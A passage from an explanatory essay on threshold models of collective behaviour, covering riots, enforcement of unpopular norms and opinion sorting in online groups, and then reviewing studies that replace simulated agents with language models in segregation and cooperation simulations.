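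Predicting what a policy will do is harder than reproducing a pattern. Ravichandran met a similar problem while building a Lego lift for a control theory course. A simple model described the lift's movements well enough, but a controller designed from it failed badly, and only a more complex model led to one that worked. A checkerboard model that produces realistic-looking segregation could likewise mislead a housing department about a policy's effects.

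## Does the same thing happen in crowds, social norms and online groups?

In the housing models, agents change other people's situation by moving home, but people can also do this without moving. Someone who joins a riot makes it safer for the next person to join, because the police are less likely to catch any one rioter in a large crowd. Someone who scolds a neighbour for breaking a rule gives the other neighbours a reason to obey it. These choices lead almost everybody or almost nobody to act, instead of producing a divided map. Members of online groups do move between groups, and they can end up separated much as agents on a checkerboard do.

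### One hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Granovetter (1978) applied Schelling's idea of a threshold to any choice between two actions, such as whether to go on strike or whether to walk out of a boring lecture. His main example is a crowd of 100 people that may riot. Here a person's *threshold* is the number of others who must be rioting before they join in, and it does not depend on like neighbours. People who have little to lose from an arrest have low thresholds, and a person with a threshold of 0 will start rioting alone.

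Suppose one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, one has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. Then replace the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2:

| People already rioting | Who joins next if thresholds are 0, 1, 2, 3 … 99 | Who joins next if thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 … 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The person with threshold 0 | The person with threshold 0 |
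| 1 | The person with threshold 1 | Nobody |
| 2 | The person with threshold 2 | |
| … | … | |
| 99 | The person with threshold 99 | |
| Final number of rioters | 100 | 1 |

The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51. Of the 99 people who are in both crowds, 98 riot in one and stand by in the other.

The outcomes differ so much because each person waits for a particular number of others to join first. In the altered crowd, nobody will join a lone rioter, so everyone else keeps waiting. The position of the gap in thresholds matters more than its size. If the person with threshold 50 had needed 51 instead, the riot would have stopped at 50 people.

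Granovetter imagines newspapers blaming the full riot on "a crowd of radicals" and the single broken window on one disturbed person in front of respectable onlookers. Both reports would be wrong about the people, and Granovetter, like Schelling, warns against inferring motives from outcomes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, describe a far more eager group that does nothing at all. Everyone in it has a threshold of 1, so all of them would join as soon as one person acted, but nobody goes first.

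### Same average, different riot

The general rule is short. Let r be the share of the crowd now rioting and F(r) the share of people whose threshold is r or lower. Then

r(next) = F(r),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Easterly's neighbourhood tips by the same kind of calculation, with white residents' tolerance in place of riot thresholds.

Granovetter used this rule on a crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 per cent. When he increased the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about 6 in 100, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. The rule gives these shares of rioters in a large crowd on either side of the jump:

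| Round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 12 | 2% | 3% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Standard deviation 13 | 3% | 6% | 8% | 12% | 23% | 94% |

On average, people are equally reluctant to join in both crowds. The more varied crowd has slightly more people who will join early, and each group that joins is just large enough to bring in the next.

Chance can also affect who is in a crowd, and so whether it riots. Suppose the thresholds in a whole city are spread evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, and each crowd is a random 100 of its residents. The probability that a crowd contains nobody with a threshold of 0, so that nobody riots, is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. In another 14 per cent of crowds, exactly one person has a threshold of 0 and nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. About half the crowds therefore have at most one rioter, even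 though everyone would riot in a crowd with exactly the city's mix of thresholds.

For this reason, two cities with the same kind of residents could have very different histories. Granovetter applies the point to Spilerman's research on American racial disorders in the 1960s, which found that the size of a city's black population was by far the best predictor of how many disorders it had. Spilerman read this as the sum of many individuals' readiness to riot. Granovetter's alternative explanation is that larger populations have more street incidents, so they would have more riots even if their residents were no readier to riot. If each incident has a 10 per cent chance of growing into a large riot, a town with one incident has a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a large riot, while a city with ten incidents has a 35 per cent chance.

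The outcome also depends on who knows whom. Suppose a man will riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of the 100 people are rioting. He has 20 friends there, 15 of them rioting, and a friend influences him as much as two strangers do. Counting each friend twice, he sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, so he joins. When Granovetter's colleague Douglas Danforth added friendships to the crowd in which all 100 had rioted, the most common result was a single rioter, because people now responded more strongly to their friends and this broke the sequence. The crowd with the gap usually stayed small, rarely passing five to ten rioters.

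### People who don't stick to their thresholds

Granovetter's people know exactly when to act and never act early. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this with a probability. When L per cent of the group are acting, a person with a threshold of T per cent acts with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L))).

In the crowd with the gap, the two people with a threshold of 2 would each have a 45 per cent chance of joining once one person had started, so the gap would hardly ever stop the riot. People in this version could also leave the riot after joining.

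Macy and Evtushenko then drew random groups of 100 from the bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2, where Granovetter had found the jump. With exact thresholds, participation reached nearly everyone in about a quarter of the groups and stalled early in the rest. With probabilistic thresholds, every group reached 100 per cent within about 25 rounds. They call this a paradox because less predictable individuals made the group more predictable. Noise has a similar effect on Zhang's board, where a few unprofitable swaps move the agents out of an arrangement that would otherwise have lasted.

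Even with the noise, groups of ten remained very hard to predict, because they contain few people who might act early and the gaps between their thresholds are wider. When thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 99, the noise made the final number only modestly easier to predict. The contrast between 100 rioters and one therefore depends on people following their thresholds exactly. Granovetter's warning about motives holds without that assumption, because groups can still get stuck at a level that doesn't match what their members want.

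### What thresholds leave out

Thresholds are hard to measure because they show only when people act. Granovetter reports one test, a 1977 dissertation by David Dozier on family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used women's characteristics to estimate each woman's threshold, the number of others who had to adopt contraception before she would. He made the estimates in 18 villages and tried to predict what happened in the other five. When the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, his predictions were far better than those from ordinary statistical methods. But some of the characteristics could only have been measured after the events he was predicting.

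As in the housing models, we can't tell from people's thresholds whether they are glad of the result. Granovetter's example is David Matza's study of delinquent boys. Most of the boys didn't think stealing cars was right, and didn't even particularly want to do it. But a boy who refused after others had joined in would lose status, so each had a low threshold. The thefts were wasteful in the same sense as the party, and we can know this only from Matza's interviews.

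### Enforcing a rule you don't believe in

Matza's boys went along with something they privately disliked. Some people go further and pressure others to do the same. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), in *The Emperor's Dilemma*, name this problem after Andersen's story, in which everyone praises clothes that nobody can see. Fear explains why people obey an unpopular norm, but it doesn't obviously explain why they would enforce one they wish would go away.

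People may enforce a norm they privately reject because they worry that others can tell their obedience is insincere. Criticising those who disobey is an easy way to look like a genuine believer. In a witch hunt, an accused person proves her sincerity by naming others. Students in one American study were privately less comfortable with heavy drinking than they thought their fellow students were. A first-year student who fears looking like a fake may celebrate drunkenness loudly, which adds to the pressure on the next student.

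The simulation has 1,000 agents on a board with joined edges, each with eight neighbours. Five of them are *true believers*, who always obey the norm. The other 995 are *sceptics*, who oppose it with a conviction S that varies evenly between 0 and 0.38. The pressure P on an agent is the number of neighbours who enforce the norm, minus the number who enforce the opposite, divided by eight. The rules are:

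- A sceptic obeys if P > S.
- A sceptic also enforces the norm if P > S + 0.125, where 0.125 is the cost of enforcing.
- A true believer enforces if more than one in eight neighbours disobeys.
- A sceptic who disobeys will push others to disobey too if S, multiplied by the share of neighbours who obey, is more than 0.125.

At the start everyone behaves as they believe, and nobody enforces anything. These rules determine how many sceptics give way under a given amount of pressure:

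| Neighbours enforcing the norm, minus those enforcing the opposite | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics who obey | 33% | 66% | 99% | 100% |
| Sceptics who also enforce | 0% | 33% | 66% | 99% |

One enforcing neighbour is never enough to turn a sceptic into an enforcer. If the five believers are scattered around the board, some of their neighbours obey but none enforce the norm themselves, so it spreads no further.

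### Who can see whom

The same five believers can take over the whole board if they live close together. Here three believers (B) stand in a line among sceptics, and the numbers give the order in which the sceptics start to enforce:

```
4 3 4
2 B 2
1 B 1
2 B 2
4 3 4
```

The two sceptics marked 1 touch all three believers. They may push back at first, but pressure from three of their eight neighbours is enough to make two-thirds of sceptics enforce the norm. Each sceptic marked 2 touches two believers and one new enforcer, so they also have three enforcing neighbours, as do the sceptics marked 3 and 4 when their turn comes. An unusually stubborn sceptic may hold out for a while, but once a fourth neighbour starts enforcing, the pressure is enough to make 99 per cent of sceptics do the same.

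From then on, the sceptics pressure one another to obey. The believers stop enforcing the norm because all their neighbours obey, but it persists.

If all 1,000 agents can see one another, this can't begin, because the five believers are only about 0.5 per cent of the people each sceptic sees, far below the 12.5 per cent that even the weakest sceptic needs before enforcing. Believers then have an effect only when they make up about a third of the population. Universal enforcement is an equilibrium whether agents can see eight people or 999, but agents who see everyone can't reach it if nearly all of them start as sceptics.

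Centola and colleagues describe this as a sampling problem. The norm spreads because some agents see a neighbourhood in which it looks much more popular than it is. They tested this by replacing some links between neighbours with links to random agents anywhere on the board. Replacing up to about 1 per cent of links made little difference. Beyond that the norm spread less often, and above 10 per cent it never spread. A sceptic just outside an enforcing neighbourhood normally shares three neighbours with an agent inside it. Random links reduce that overlap, often to one, which isn't enough to make anyone enforce the norm.

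Having more believers can also reduce obedience. Believers whose neighbours mostly obey don't enforce the norm, so when many believers are scattered, pockets of disobedience survive among them. Sceptics in the same position would keep up the pressure in order to look sincere. Centola and colleagues found conditions in which five clustered believers could achieve what 500 could not. Adding five equally determined opponents made no difference to their success.

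In a further experiment, sceptics who had enforced the norm for long enough came to believe in it, which caused the norm to collapse. The converts no longer needed to prove their sincerity, so they stopped enforcing. This reduced the pressure on their neighbours, and the remaining sceptics stopped enforcing too. In the run that Centola and colleagues show, two-thirds of the population ended up disobeying, even though the norm had more sincere supporters than before.

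More than 99 per cent of the agents oppose the universally enforced norm, so it is about as close to an outcome nobody wanted as any result in these models. It is less certain that real norms work this way. Centola and colleagues know of no empirical studies that clearly favour their mechanism over others, such as people wrongly expecting to be punished. Insincere enforcers are hard to study because they behave like sincere ones.

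Some evidence goes against the claim that a limited view misleads people. James Kitts studied student housing cooperatives with vegetarian rules that members publicly enforced and privately broke. Members overestimated support for the rules, as the story of the emperor's new clothes would suggest. But they had a more accurate picture where arrangements encouraged close local contact, because people admit to their friends that they break the rules. In the simulations, neighbours see each other's behaviour but never confide in each other.

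### Leaving a group where almost nobody agrees

In online groups, people can respond to disagreement by leaving. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) adapts Schelling's model to forums and chat groups. Each user holds one of two fixed opinions and belongs to one of 20 communities. On their turn, a user meets ten random members of their community and leaves if the share who agree with them is at or below a tolerance level θ. The user then joins another community at random, without knowing who is in it.

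The 2025 version gives the total number of users as 100, but that was probably the size of each community. The peer-reviewed version, *Echo chambers can emerge without algorithmic personalization or a preference for homogeneity* (Törnberg, 2026), gives 2,000 users, or about 100 per community, and the same total of 100,000 turns. With only 100 users in total, each community would have five users, so nobody could meet ten different members. All four of a user's fellow members would also disagree with them 1 time in 16, so users would often leave even at θ = 0, where Törnberg reports almost no movement.

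In an evenly mixed community, the number who agree among the ten follows the same arithmetic as ten coin tosses:

- If θ is below 0.1, a user leaves only when nobody agrees. The chance is 1/1,024, or about 0.001.
- If θ is at least 0.1 but below 0.2, a user also leaves when exactly one person agrees, which can happen in ten ways. The chance is 11/1,024, or about 0.011.

Nothing changes between these steps, because a share of ten people can only be a whole number of tenths. Communities stayed mixed at the lower rate, but at the higher rate they were almost completely sorted by opinion after about 50 turns per user. Törnberg got similar results with 1,000 to 8,000 users and with 10 to 80 communities.

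A departure rate of 1 per cent sounds too small to sort anything. But it applies on every turn, so a user in a community that stayed evenly mixed would have a 42 per cent chance of leaving at least once in 50 turns. Small imbalances also have a large effect on who leaves:

| Share of the community holding the minority opinion | 50% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a minority member leaves on each turn | 1.1% | 4.6% | 15% | 38% |
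| Chance that a majority member leaves on each turn | 1.1% | 0.17% | 0.01% | 0.0004% |

In a community split 60 to 40, members of the minority are about 28 times as likely to leave as members of the majority. Every departure makes the community more one-sided and the next departure more likely. Communities of 100 people with random opinions often start with a split of 55 to 45, so most of them begin with an imbalance that departures can widen.

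### Is a preference for similarity really unnecessary?

The 2025 title is not quite right that sorting can emerge without "homophily preferences", meaning a liking for people similar to oneself. A user who leaves because too few people agree has such a preference, and Törnberg's text describes the leaving rule as a weak form of it. If users didn't care at all whether others agreed with them, nobody would leave and the communities would stay mixed. The 2026 title rules out only "a preference for homogeneity", which fits the model because no user wants a uniform community.

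The preference is also stronger than Törnberg's description suggests. He describes users as requiring about a tenth of the people they meet to agree with them, but a user at θ = 0.1 leaves when exactly one in ten agrees, so staying requires two in ten, or 20 per cent. That is still less than on a checkerboard, which does not segregate until agents need three like neighbours out of eight.

Törnberg concludes that online groups amplify Schelling's effect, partly because people check their surroundings more often. An agent on the checkerboard looks at the same eight neighbours until one of them moves, while an online user meets ten new people every turn and eventually meets too few who agree. Larger samples would make this much rarer. A user who met 20 people and left when two or fewer agreed would leave an evenly mixed community only 0.02 per cent of the time. Seeing only a few people at a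 time therefore starts the process here, as it does with the unpopular norm and on the checkerboard.

The sorting is unplanned rather than unwanted, as it is under the threshold rule in housing. Törnberg says in the early version that communities can sort even if most users prefer diversity, but no user in the model has that preference.

### Would a filter keep groups mixed?

In Törnberg's model, strengthening a "filter bubble", in which a platform's algorithm shows users mostly posts they agree with, sharply reduced sorting at θ = 0.1. Törnberg simulated the filter by choosing a fixed share of each user's ten contacts from those who agreed with them, without changing the community's membership. Many people instead blame filter bubbles for online separation.

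If the platform guarantees one agreeing contact, a user in an evenly mixed community leaves only when the other nine all disagree, which happens 0.2 per cent of the time. If it guarantees two, the user never leaves. About 60 per cent of that user's contacts then agree, including the two the platform supplied, compared with nearly all of them in a community that has sorted. The filter therefore gives users more varied contacts than they would have had without it.

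This follows almost directly from the assumption that disagreement only makes people leave. If the people we meet also change what we think, as other modellers assume, a filter can have the opposite effect. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* reviews several such models. In one, whether personalised ranking increases polarisation depends largely on how people's opinions respond to one another. In another, filtering strengthens echo chambers that people's own thinking already produces. Deliberately showing people more opposing views may not work either. The Oxford Internet Institute describes a model by Christian Blex and Taha Yasseri in which people prefer similar contacts and even strong intervention by the algorithm might not prevent fragmentation.

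### Following people instead of joining groups

Törnberg argued in 2025 that the same chain reaction is unlikely on platforms such as Twitter/X, where people follow individuals. When a user leaves a forum, those who agreed with him lose an ally and may leave as well, whereas unfollowing someone changes only the user's own feed. Even if the link is mutual, as in a Facebook friendship, the person dropped loses a contact who disagreed with her, which doesn't make her less content. Users could therefore end up with similar contacts, but no more similar than they wanted.

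The argument is sound if opinions are fixed, but *On the Inevitability of Online Echo Chambers (2019)* models users whose opinions change. They see what their contacts share, shift their opinions towards some of it, and drop contacts they disagree with. In the model, even a little influence and a little unfriending quickly split the network into separate, uniform communities. Unfollowing someone can therefore affect other people, because the user sees different messages and may then think and share differently, which changes what his own followers see.

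Törnberg also cited studies of real platforms that, in his account, found more varied contact on Twitter/X than on Reddit or Telegram, which are organised around groups. But one of those studies, by Matteo Cinelli and colleagues in 2021, found that users sorted by opinion more on Facebook and Twitter than on Reddit. In the 2026 version, Törnberg leaves out the comparison and says instead that networks separate gradually, as people choose contacts similar to themselves, and would stay relatively mixed under conditions in which groups become sorted.

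Studies of echo chambers on real platforms have also reached conflicting conclusions. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*, attribute this to a failure to distinguish hostile messages from friendly ones. If a researcher only counts who replies to whom, two camps that constantly insult each other look well mixed. Hostile exchanges are a problem for the leaving rule too, because some people who meet disagreement stay and argue.

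### Do people leave when they don't fit in?

Törnberg checked the leaving rule against r/MensRights, a Reddit forum that began with fairly varied views and became more uniform. He used every comment from 2008 to 2015 by people who had posted at least five times and in at least two different months. He used a language program to convert each person's comments in a month into numbers representing their meaning, so he could measure how far the person was from the forum's average.

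Among the quarter of users closest to the average, 13.5 per cent stopped posting for at least the next six months, compared with 20 per cent of the quarter furthest from it. People who stood out were more likely to leave, as the rule assumes, though most of them stayed.

This doesn't show that disagreement drove them out. A person may be far from the average because he writes about unusual topics, and he may stop posting because he has lost interest in Reddit. Törnberg mentions both possibilities and calls the analysis a check on plausibility, not a test of the model. The data cover only one forum, so they don't show where people went next. In the model, departures sort the whole system only because people who leave one group join another and change the balance there. To test that, researchers would have to follow people across many groups and check whether one departure makes like-minded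 members more likely to leave soon after.

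## What happens when the simulated people are language models?

The rioters, reluctant norm-enforcers and forum users in these simulations all follow rules that a researcher wrote down in full. Researchers can now leave the agents' choices to a large language model, a program like the one behind ChatGPT that replies to text with text. At each turn, the simulation counts an agent's neighbours, describes them in a short text called a *prompt*, sends it to the model and carries out the move named in the reply. A simulated person who chooses this way is called a *language-model agent*.

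With language-model agents, the researcher no longer has to write down the preference. Anyone can read a threshold model's code and see, for example, that an agent's preference is for at least 30 per cent of its neighbours to be like it. A language-model agent's preferences depend on the model's training and the wording of the prompt, and researchers can discover them only by observing what the agent does. The noise is also different, because a language model picks its words partly at random and can misread its surroundings or decline to answer, which threshold agents never do.

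### Replacing a single rule

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, made a minimal change to an ordinary checkerboard simulation with 20 by 20 squares and about 320 agents. They gave one agent a language model and used it only to decide which neighbours were like that agent. The neighbours introduced themselves with "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and the model was prompted to like only blue or only red. The ordinary threshold rule still determined whether the agent moved.

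The two smallest Qwen3.5 models failed preliminary trials. One treated a neighbour who praised the sky as different from a blue agent, and the other got stuck when it had three neighbours to sort. The next size up passed every trial, so the researchers used it on the board. The share of content agents rose from about 65 per cent to nearly 100 per cent within 60 steps, just as it did without the language model.

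That result was almost certain in advance. One agent in 320 can directly change the share of content agents by only 0.3 percentage points, and the estimates were accurate to about 5 points, so even a model that sorted every neighbour wrongly would probably have gone unnoticed. Using the model also made the simulation much slower. Twenty runs took 8,917 seconds instead of 2, and they would have taken about a month if all 320 agents had used the model, one call at a time.

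In *SocioVerse2*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026; a different Zhang from the author of the swapping model) replaced every agent's rule with a language model. They tested their simulation platform, also called SocioVerse2, on ten classic models, including Schelling's, with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B making the decisions. They scored each run from 0 to 1 by how closely its results matched the average of the rule-based runs. New rule-based runs averaged 0.911 rather than 1 because chance makes every run a little different. Runs with language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900.

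On the checkerboard, when the prompt contained only the numbers that the threshold rule uses, all the agents were content by step 12, as they were under the rule itself. When the prompt also described moving costs, patience and attachment to the present home, the agents moved less readily and took until step 18 to become content, but the board ended just as segregated. These runs show that a language model can apply a rule it is given, but not what it would choose without one.

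### Taking a model's advice on where to live

In *Observing Micromotives and Macrobehavior of Large Language Models*, Cheng, Qu and colleagues (2025) simulated people who ask a language model whether they should move and then do as it suggests. They placed 360 agents on a 20 by 20 board. The agents belonged to two groups, either young and old people, men and women, white and black people, or believers and atheists. The main models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Qwen2-72B, all of which now have successors.

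The researchers told the model which group it belonged to and how many of the eight surrounding places its own group occupied. The model then rated the answers "Yes, I want to move" and "No, I don't want to move" from 0 to 10. After ten repetitions, they turned the average ratings *y* and *n* into a willingness to move,

e^y / (e^y + e^n),

which is the swap formula again, with the difference between two ratings in place of the gain in utility. Average ratings of 7 for moving and 5 for staying give a willingness of 0.88. These numbers then set the moving rule on the board.

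All five models' ratings produced substantial segregation. Their average scores were all between 0.277 and 0.294 on an index where a higher score means less segregation. Cheng and colleagues conclude that segregation occurs whether or not a model does well on standard tests of bias.

The prompt is a simpler explanation for the agreement. In it, the researchers told the model that its satisfaction is higher if many people of its own group live nearby, and lower if many of the other group do. They added this rule because the models otherwise considered factors that Schelling's model leaves out. But in adding it they specified the preference themselves, and the models' ratings mostly restated it.

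Cheng and colleagues also tried two plainer prompts, which stated how many neighbours were from the same group and asked for a yes or a no. With these prompts, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of the small MiniCPM model scored between 0.97 and 1, which means there was hardly any segregation. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a failure of the plain prompts because the answers were erratic. The scores could equally mean that these models had no steady preference for their own group until a prompt supplied one.

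Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined every question about white and black neighbours and suggested judging an area by its safety and amenities instead, but it rated the other groups as asked. Its refusal may be better evidence of how it was trained than any of the ratings.

### What the random movers do to the result

Cheng and colleagues tested how segregation depends on the number of people who take the advice by letting some agents follow GPT-4o while the rest chose at random. When every agent followed GPT-4o, the board was highly segregated. The average share of like neighbours fell as the number of random agents increased, and it was back near its starting value of 51 per cent when about 60 per cent of agents chose at random. The researchers call 40 per cent of people following the model a tipping point, beyond which more followers mean more segregation.

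Most of this curve comes from the random agents. Suppose that a share *f* of the agents follows advice that separates them perfectly, while the others are scattered evenly over the board. A follower's neighbours are then followers of its own group with probability f, and random agents, half of whom are like it, with probability 1 − f. A random agent has on average half like neighbours wherever it lands. The average share of like neighbours is

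S = f·(f + (1 − f)/2) + (1 − f)/2 = (1 + f²)/2.

| Share of agents following the advice | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average share of like neighbours | 50% | 52% | 58% | 68% | 82% | 100% |

Even perfectly effective advice would therefore add only 8 points when 40 per cent follow it. In the simulation, the random agents also keep moving and disturb any cluster that forms, so the near-zero rise is unsurprising. The formula has no term specific to language models, and Schelling's own threshold agents would give a similar curve if mixed with random movers.

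The comparison also assumes that people who don't consult a language model have no preferences. In the Los Angeles survey, most respondents wanted their own group to live in at least three of the eight nearest homes. If people already behave like threshold agents, the city segregates even if nobody follows the model, and the advice could increase segregation, reduce it or make no difference. A fairer test would give the other agents preferences measured in surveys. Cheng and colleagues accept that their curve shows a possible pattern and doesn't establish a threshold for real societies.

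### Selfish models and generous ones

In the block city, selfish agents crowd together although they would all be better off spread out. This gives a clearer test of a language model's choices, because the researcher can calculate how much each move harms others. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025) rebuilt the city in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, with 225 language-model agents in nine blocks of 50 homes. An agent's utility is 1 in a half-full block and 0.5 in a full one, as in the earlier city with m = 0.5, so the best arrangement has 25 agents in every block.

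Each agent's prompt contained the utility formula, the population of every block, the latest moves by others and instructions for calculating the total utility of all residents. The agent had to give a decision and a short reason that considered both its own reward and that total. In half of the runs, agents could post anonymous messages on a public board and "like" those of others. After each round, the less popular half of the messages disappeared.

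The table gives the *efficiency*, which is the final total utility divided by the highest possible total. In the last column there is no board, but the prompt tells agents to consider how their moves affect other people's decisions and to plan for the long term.

| Model | No board | Message board | No board, told to think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.856 | 0.934 | 0.936 |
| o3-mini | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.855 |
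| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0.928 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the message board, o3-mini's figures for efficiency (0.857) and inequality between blocks exactly match an arrangement in which two blocks are empty and the other seven hold 32 or 33 agents each. No agent can gain by moving alone, since moving to an empty block would give it a utility of 0.04. The selfish agents in the earlier block city ended up even more crowded, with a utility of 0.63, because noise kept setting off further avalanches.

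The o1-mini agents would have done better to stay where they were. In one agent's log, total utility fell from 210.4 out of 225 in the first round (0.935 per agent) to 192.7 in the tenth (0.856 per agent).

The logs also show how much weight an agent gave to others. In the first round, the same o1-mini agent moved because its own utility would rise from 0.96 to 0.98, although the total would fall by 1.44. In the block city model, only an agent with α below 0.014 would make that move. A DeepSeek-R1 agent accepted a fall in its own utility from 0.98 to 0.96 to raise the total by 1.40. Li and colleagues present this as altruistic sacrifice, and it is, but any α above 0.014 would be enough to choose it. The two models made opposite choices in a situation where even a tiny regard for others is enough to change the decision.

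Li and colleagues sort the models into "Adaptive Egoists", which are selfish until social pressure changes them, and "Altruistic Optimizers". The labels fit some models better than others. With no board, 54.5 per cent of o3-mini's moves lowered total utility while raising the mover's or leaving it unchanged, and 53.8 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves raised the total without any gain to the mover. But Qwen2.5-7B, which they class as an egoist, made no selfish moves in that condition. A third of its moves harmed both the mover and everyone else, which looks more like miscalculation than selfishness.

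### Did the message board create a norm?

With o1-mini, the board raised efficiency from 0.856 to 0.934. Its most popular message, with 1,981 likes, urged residents to keep densities balanced by staying in their neighbourhoods. Li and colleagues infer that talking created a social norm that made selfish agents more considerate.

The board's effect may owe little to the agents' influence on one another, for two reasons. First, the prompt that introduces the board includes an example post suggesting that moving might be better for everyone if it balances out density, and the norm that emerged was close to that example. Second, o1-mini reached 0.936 without any board when two sentences added to the prompt told agents to think about how their moves affect other people's decisions and to plan for the long term. Those sentences helped as much as the board did.

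Li and colleagues report one figure for each condition and no spread between runs, so small differences such as o3-mini's are hard to interpret. They also suggest that the egoists simulate people better, because people are often selfish and respond to social pressure. They did not compare the egoists with human players, but propose doing so as the next step.

### Chicago with language-model households

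Zhang and colleagues also used SocioVerse2 to simulate a real city, Chicago. Using the 2010 census, which divides the city into 781 tracts, they represented its 2.65 million residents with 19,235 households. These households were of 241 types, which differed in race, income, family and kind of neighbourhood. DeepSeek-V3 determined whether a household was content and, if it wasn't, where it should move.

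The simulation did not have to segregate a mixed city. It started from the real map, after the researchers had moved 15 per cent of the households to random places, and the question was whether the old pattern would return within 15 steps. The table gives the dissimilarity index between white residents and each of the other groups:

| | Black–white | Hispanic–white | Asian–white |
|---|---|---|---|
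| Census of 2010 | 0.835 | 0.608 | 0.434 |
| After moving 15% of households at random | 0.716 | 0.500 | 0.423 |
| After 15 steps with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.782 | 0.577 | 0.435 |

The households recovered about 55 per cent of the lost black–white segregation and 71 per cent of the lost Hispanic–white segregation. Rule-based households on the same map, with the same limits on moves and arrivals, gave these black–white figures:

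- Random moves reduced the index to about 0.05.
- A 50 per cent threshold gave 0.743 when households moved to random tracts, and 0.788 when they chose the best available tract.
- Thresholds set separately for each group gave 0.875, well above the census.
- A smooth utility rule, which weighed race together with factors such as housing cost and schools, gave 0.839.

On the black–white index alone, the smooth rule came closest to the census, and the plain threshold with the best available tract did slightly better than the language model. Zhang and colleagues base their case on all three indices. The two rules that reached the census figure for black and white residents separated Asian and white residents too much, while DeepSeek-V3 did not. But the random displacement had lowered the Asian–white index by only 0.011, so the simulation would also have scored well on that index if no household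 had moved afterward.

The researchers still set many of the households' preferences themselves. They gave each type of household an ideal percentage of its own group, a rate of moving and weights for seven concerns, all based on published sociological studies. They also added controls to keep households from sorting too far, including a ceiling on their own group's share. When they removed the limits on movement in a smaller area of 218 tracts, segregation rose above the census level.

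A more informative experiment in that area removed race from the prompt. The black–white index fell by 0.033, compared with a rise of 0.110 when race was included. So the households' return to the old pattern depended on information about race and wasn't a side effect of house prices or schools. The experiment doesn't show whether DeepSeek-V3 was applying the household's stated ideal or drawing on training text about who lives where in Chicago, since both require the household's race.

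### The same person in a different format

A threshold agent behaves the same however the programmer lays out the code. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same is true of language-model agents. They first used a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

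The prompt described every player as strategic and keen to maximise its points, and only the format of the description varied. Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time when the description was a plain paragraph and 23.0 per cent of the time when it was a bullet list. The largest difference between any two formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

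Interaction made the problem worse for most models. Switching from paragraph to list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against opponents with a fixed strategy, and by 75 points against a copy of itself. The error compounds because a slightly less cooperative player provokes a less cooperative reply, which provokes another. For DeepSeek-V3.2, interaction made the difference smaller.

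In the second setting, which resembles a social-media platform, a hundred agents with fixed opinions about whether governments should regulate advanced AI saw posts from their neighbours in a network. They could post, repost, reply or stay silent for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues wrote the same personas either as bullet points or as prose. With GPT-5.2, the agents chose the same type of action with both formats 99.7 per cent of the time, but replied to or reposted the same person only 55.1 per cent of the time. With prose personas, they interacted with the other camp more often. They also ended 0.194 lower on a measure of how far people interact with those who share their opinion, where 0 means no such tendency and 1 means complete sorting.

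The choice between bullet points and prose had a larger effect than a change to the social structure under study. An earlier version of the audit, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), changed the starting network so that more of its links joined people who agreed, which should matter under any theory of echo chambers. On the same measure, also with GPT-5.2, the result rose from 0.142 to 0.287.

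The two versions also differ on which other settings matter. In the earlier one, the number of posts agents saw made a significant difference with GPT-5.2, but how often they became active did not. The reverse was true in the later version, perhaps because the researchers changed the settings they compared.

In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) added a one-sentence rule to each agent's profile and compared the outcome with that of an otherwise identical run without the rule. In a game about contributing to a common fund, contributions rose or fell depending on how the rule phrased a dislike of inequality. Moving the same sentence to another place in the profile could also change its effect.

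### Too little variety

Running a simulation with several wordings and models can expose these problems. It is harder to notice that the agents are too much alike. Li and colleagues cite research finding that language-model agents tend to resemble an average person because training favours mainstream patterns. In their own runs, all 225 agents used the same model and nearly the same prompt.

An outcome can depend on how much people vary, even when the average is right. Granovetter's crowds had the same average threshold for joining a riot, but a slightly wider spread of thresholds turned a small riot into one that nearly everybody joined. If a language model gave everyone the average threshold, nobody would start a riot. Housing simulations with six types of survey respondent produced less segregation than those where everyone had the same preference, so uniform agents would tend to exaggerate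 segregation.

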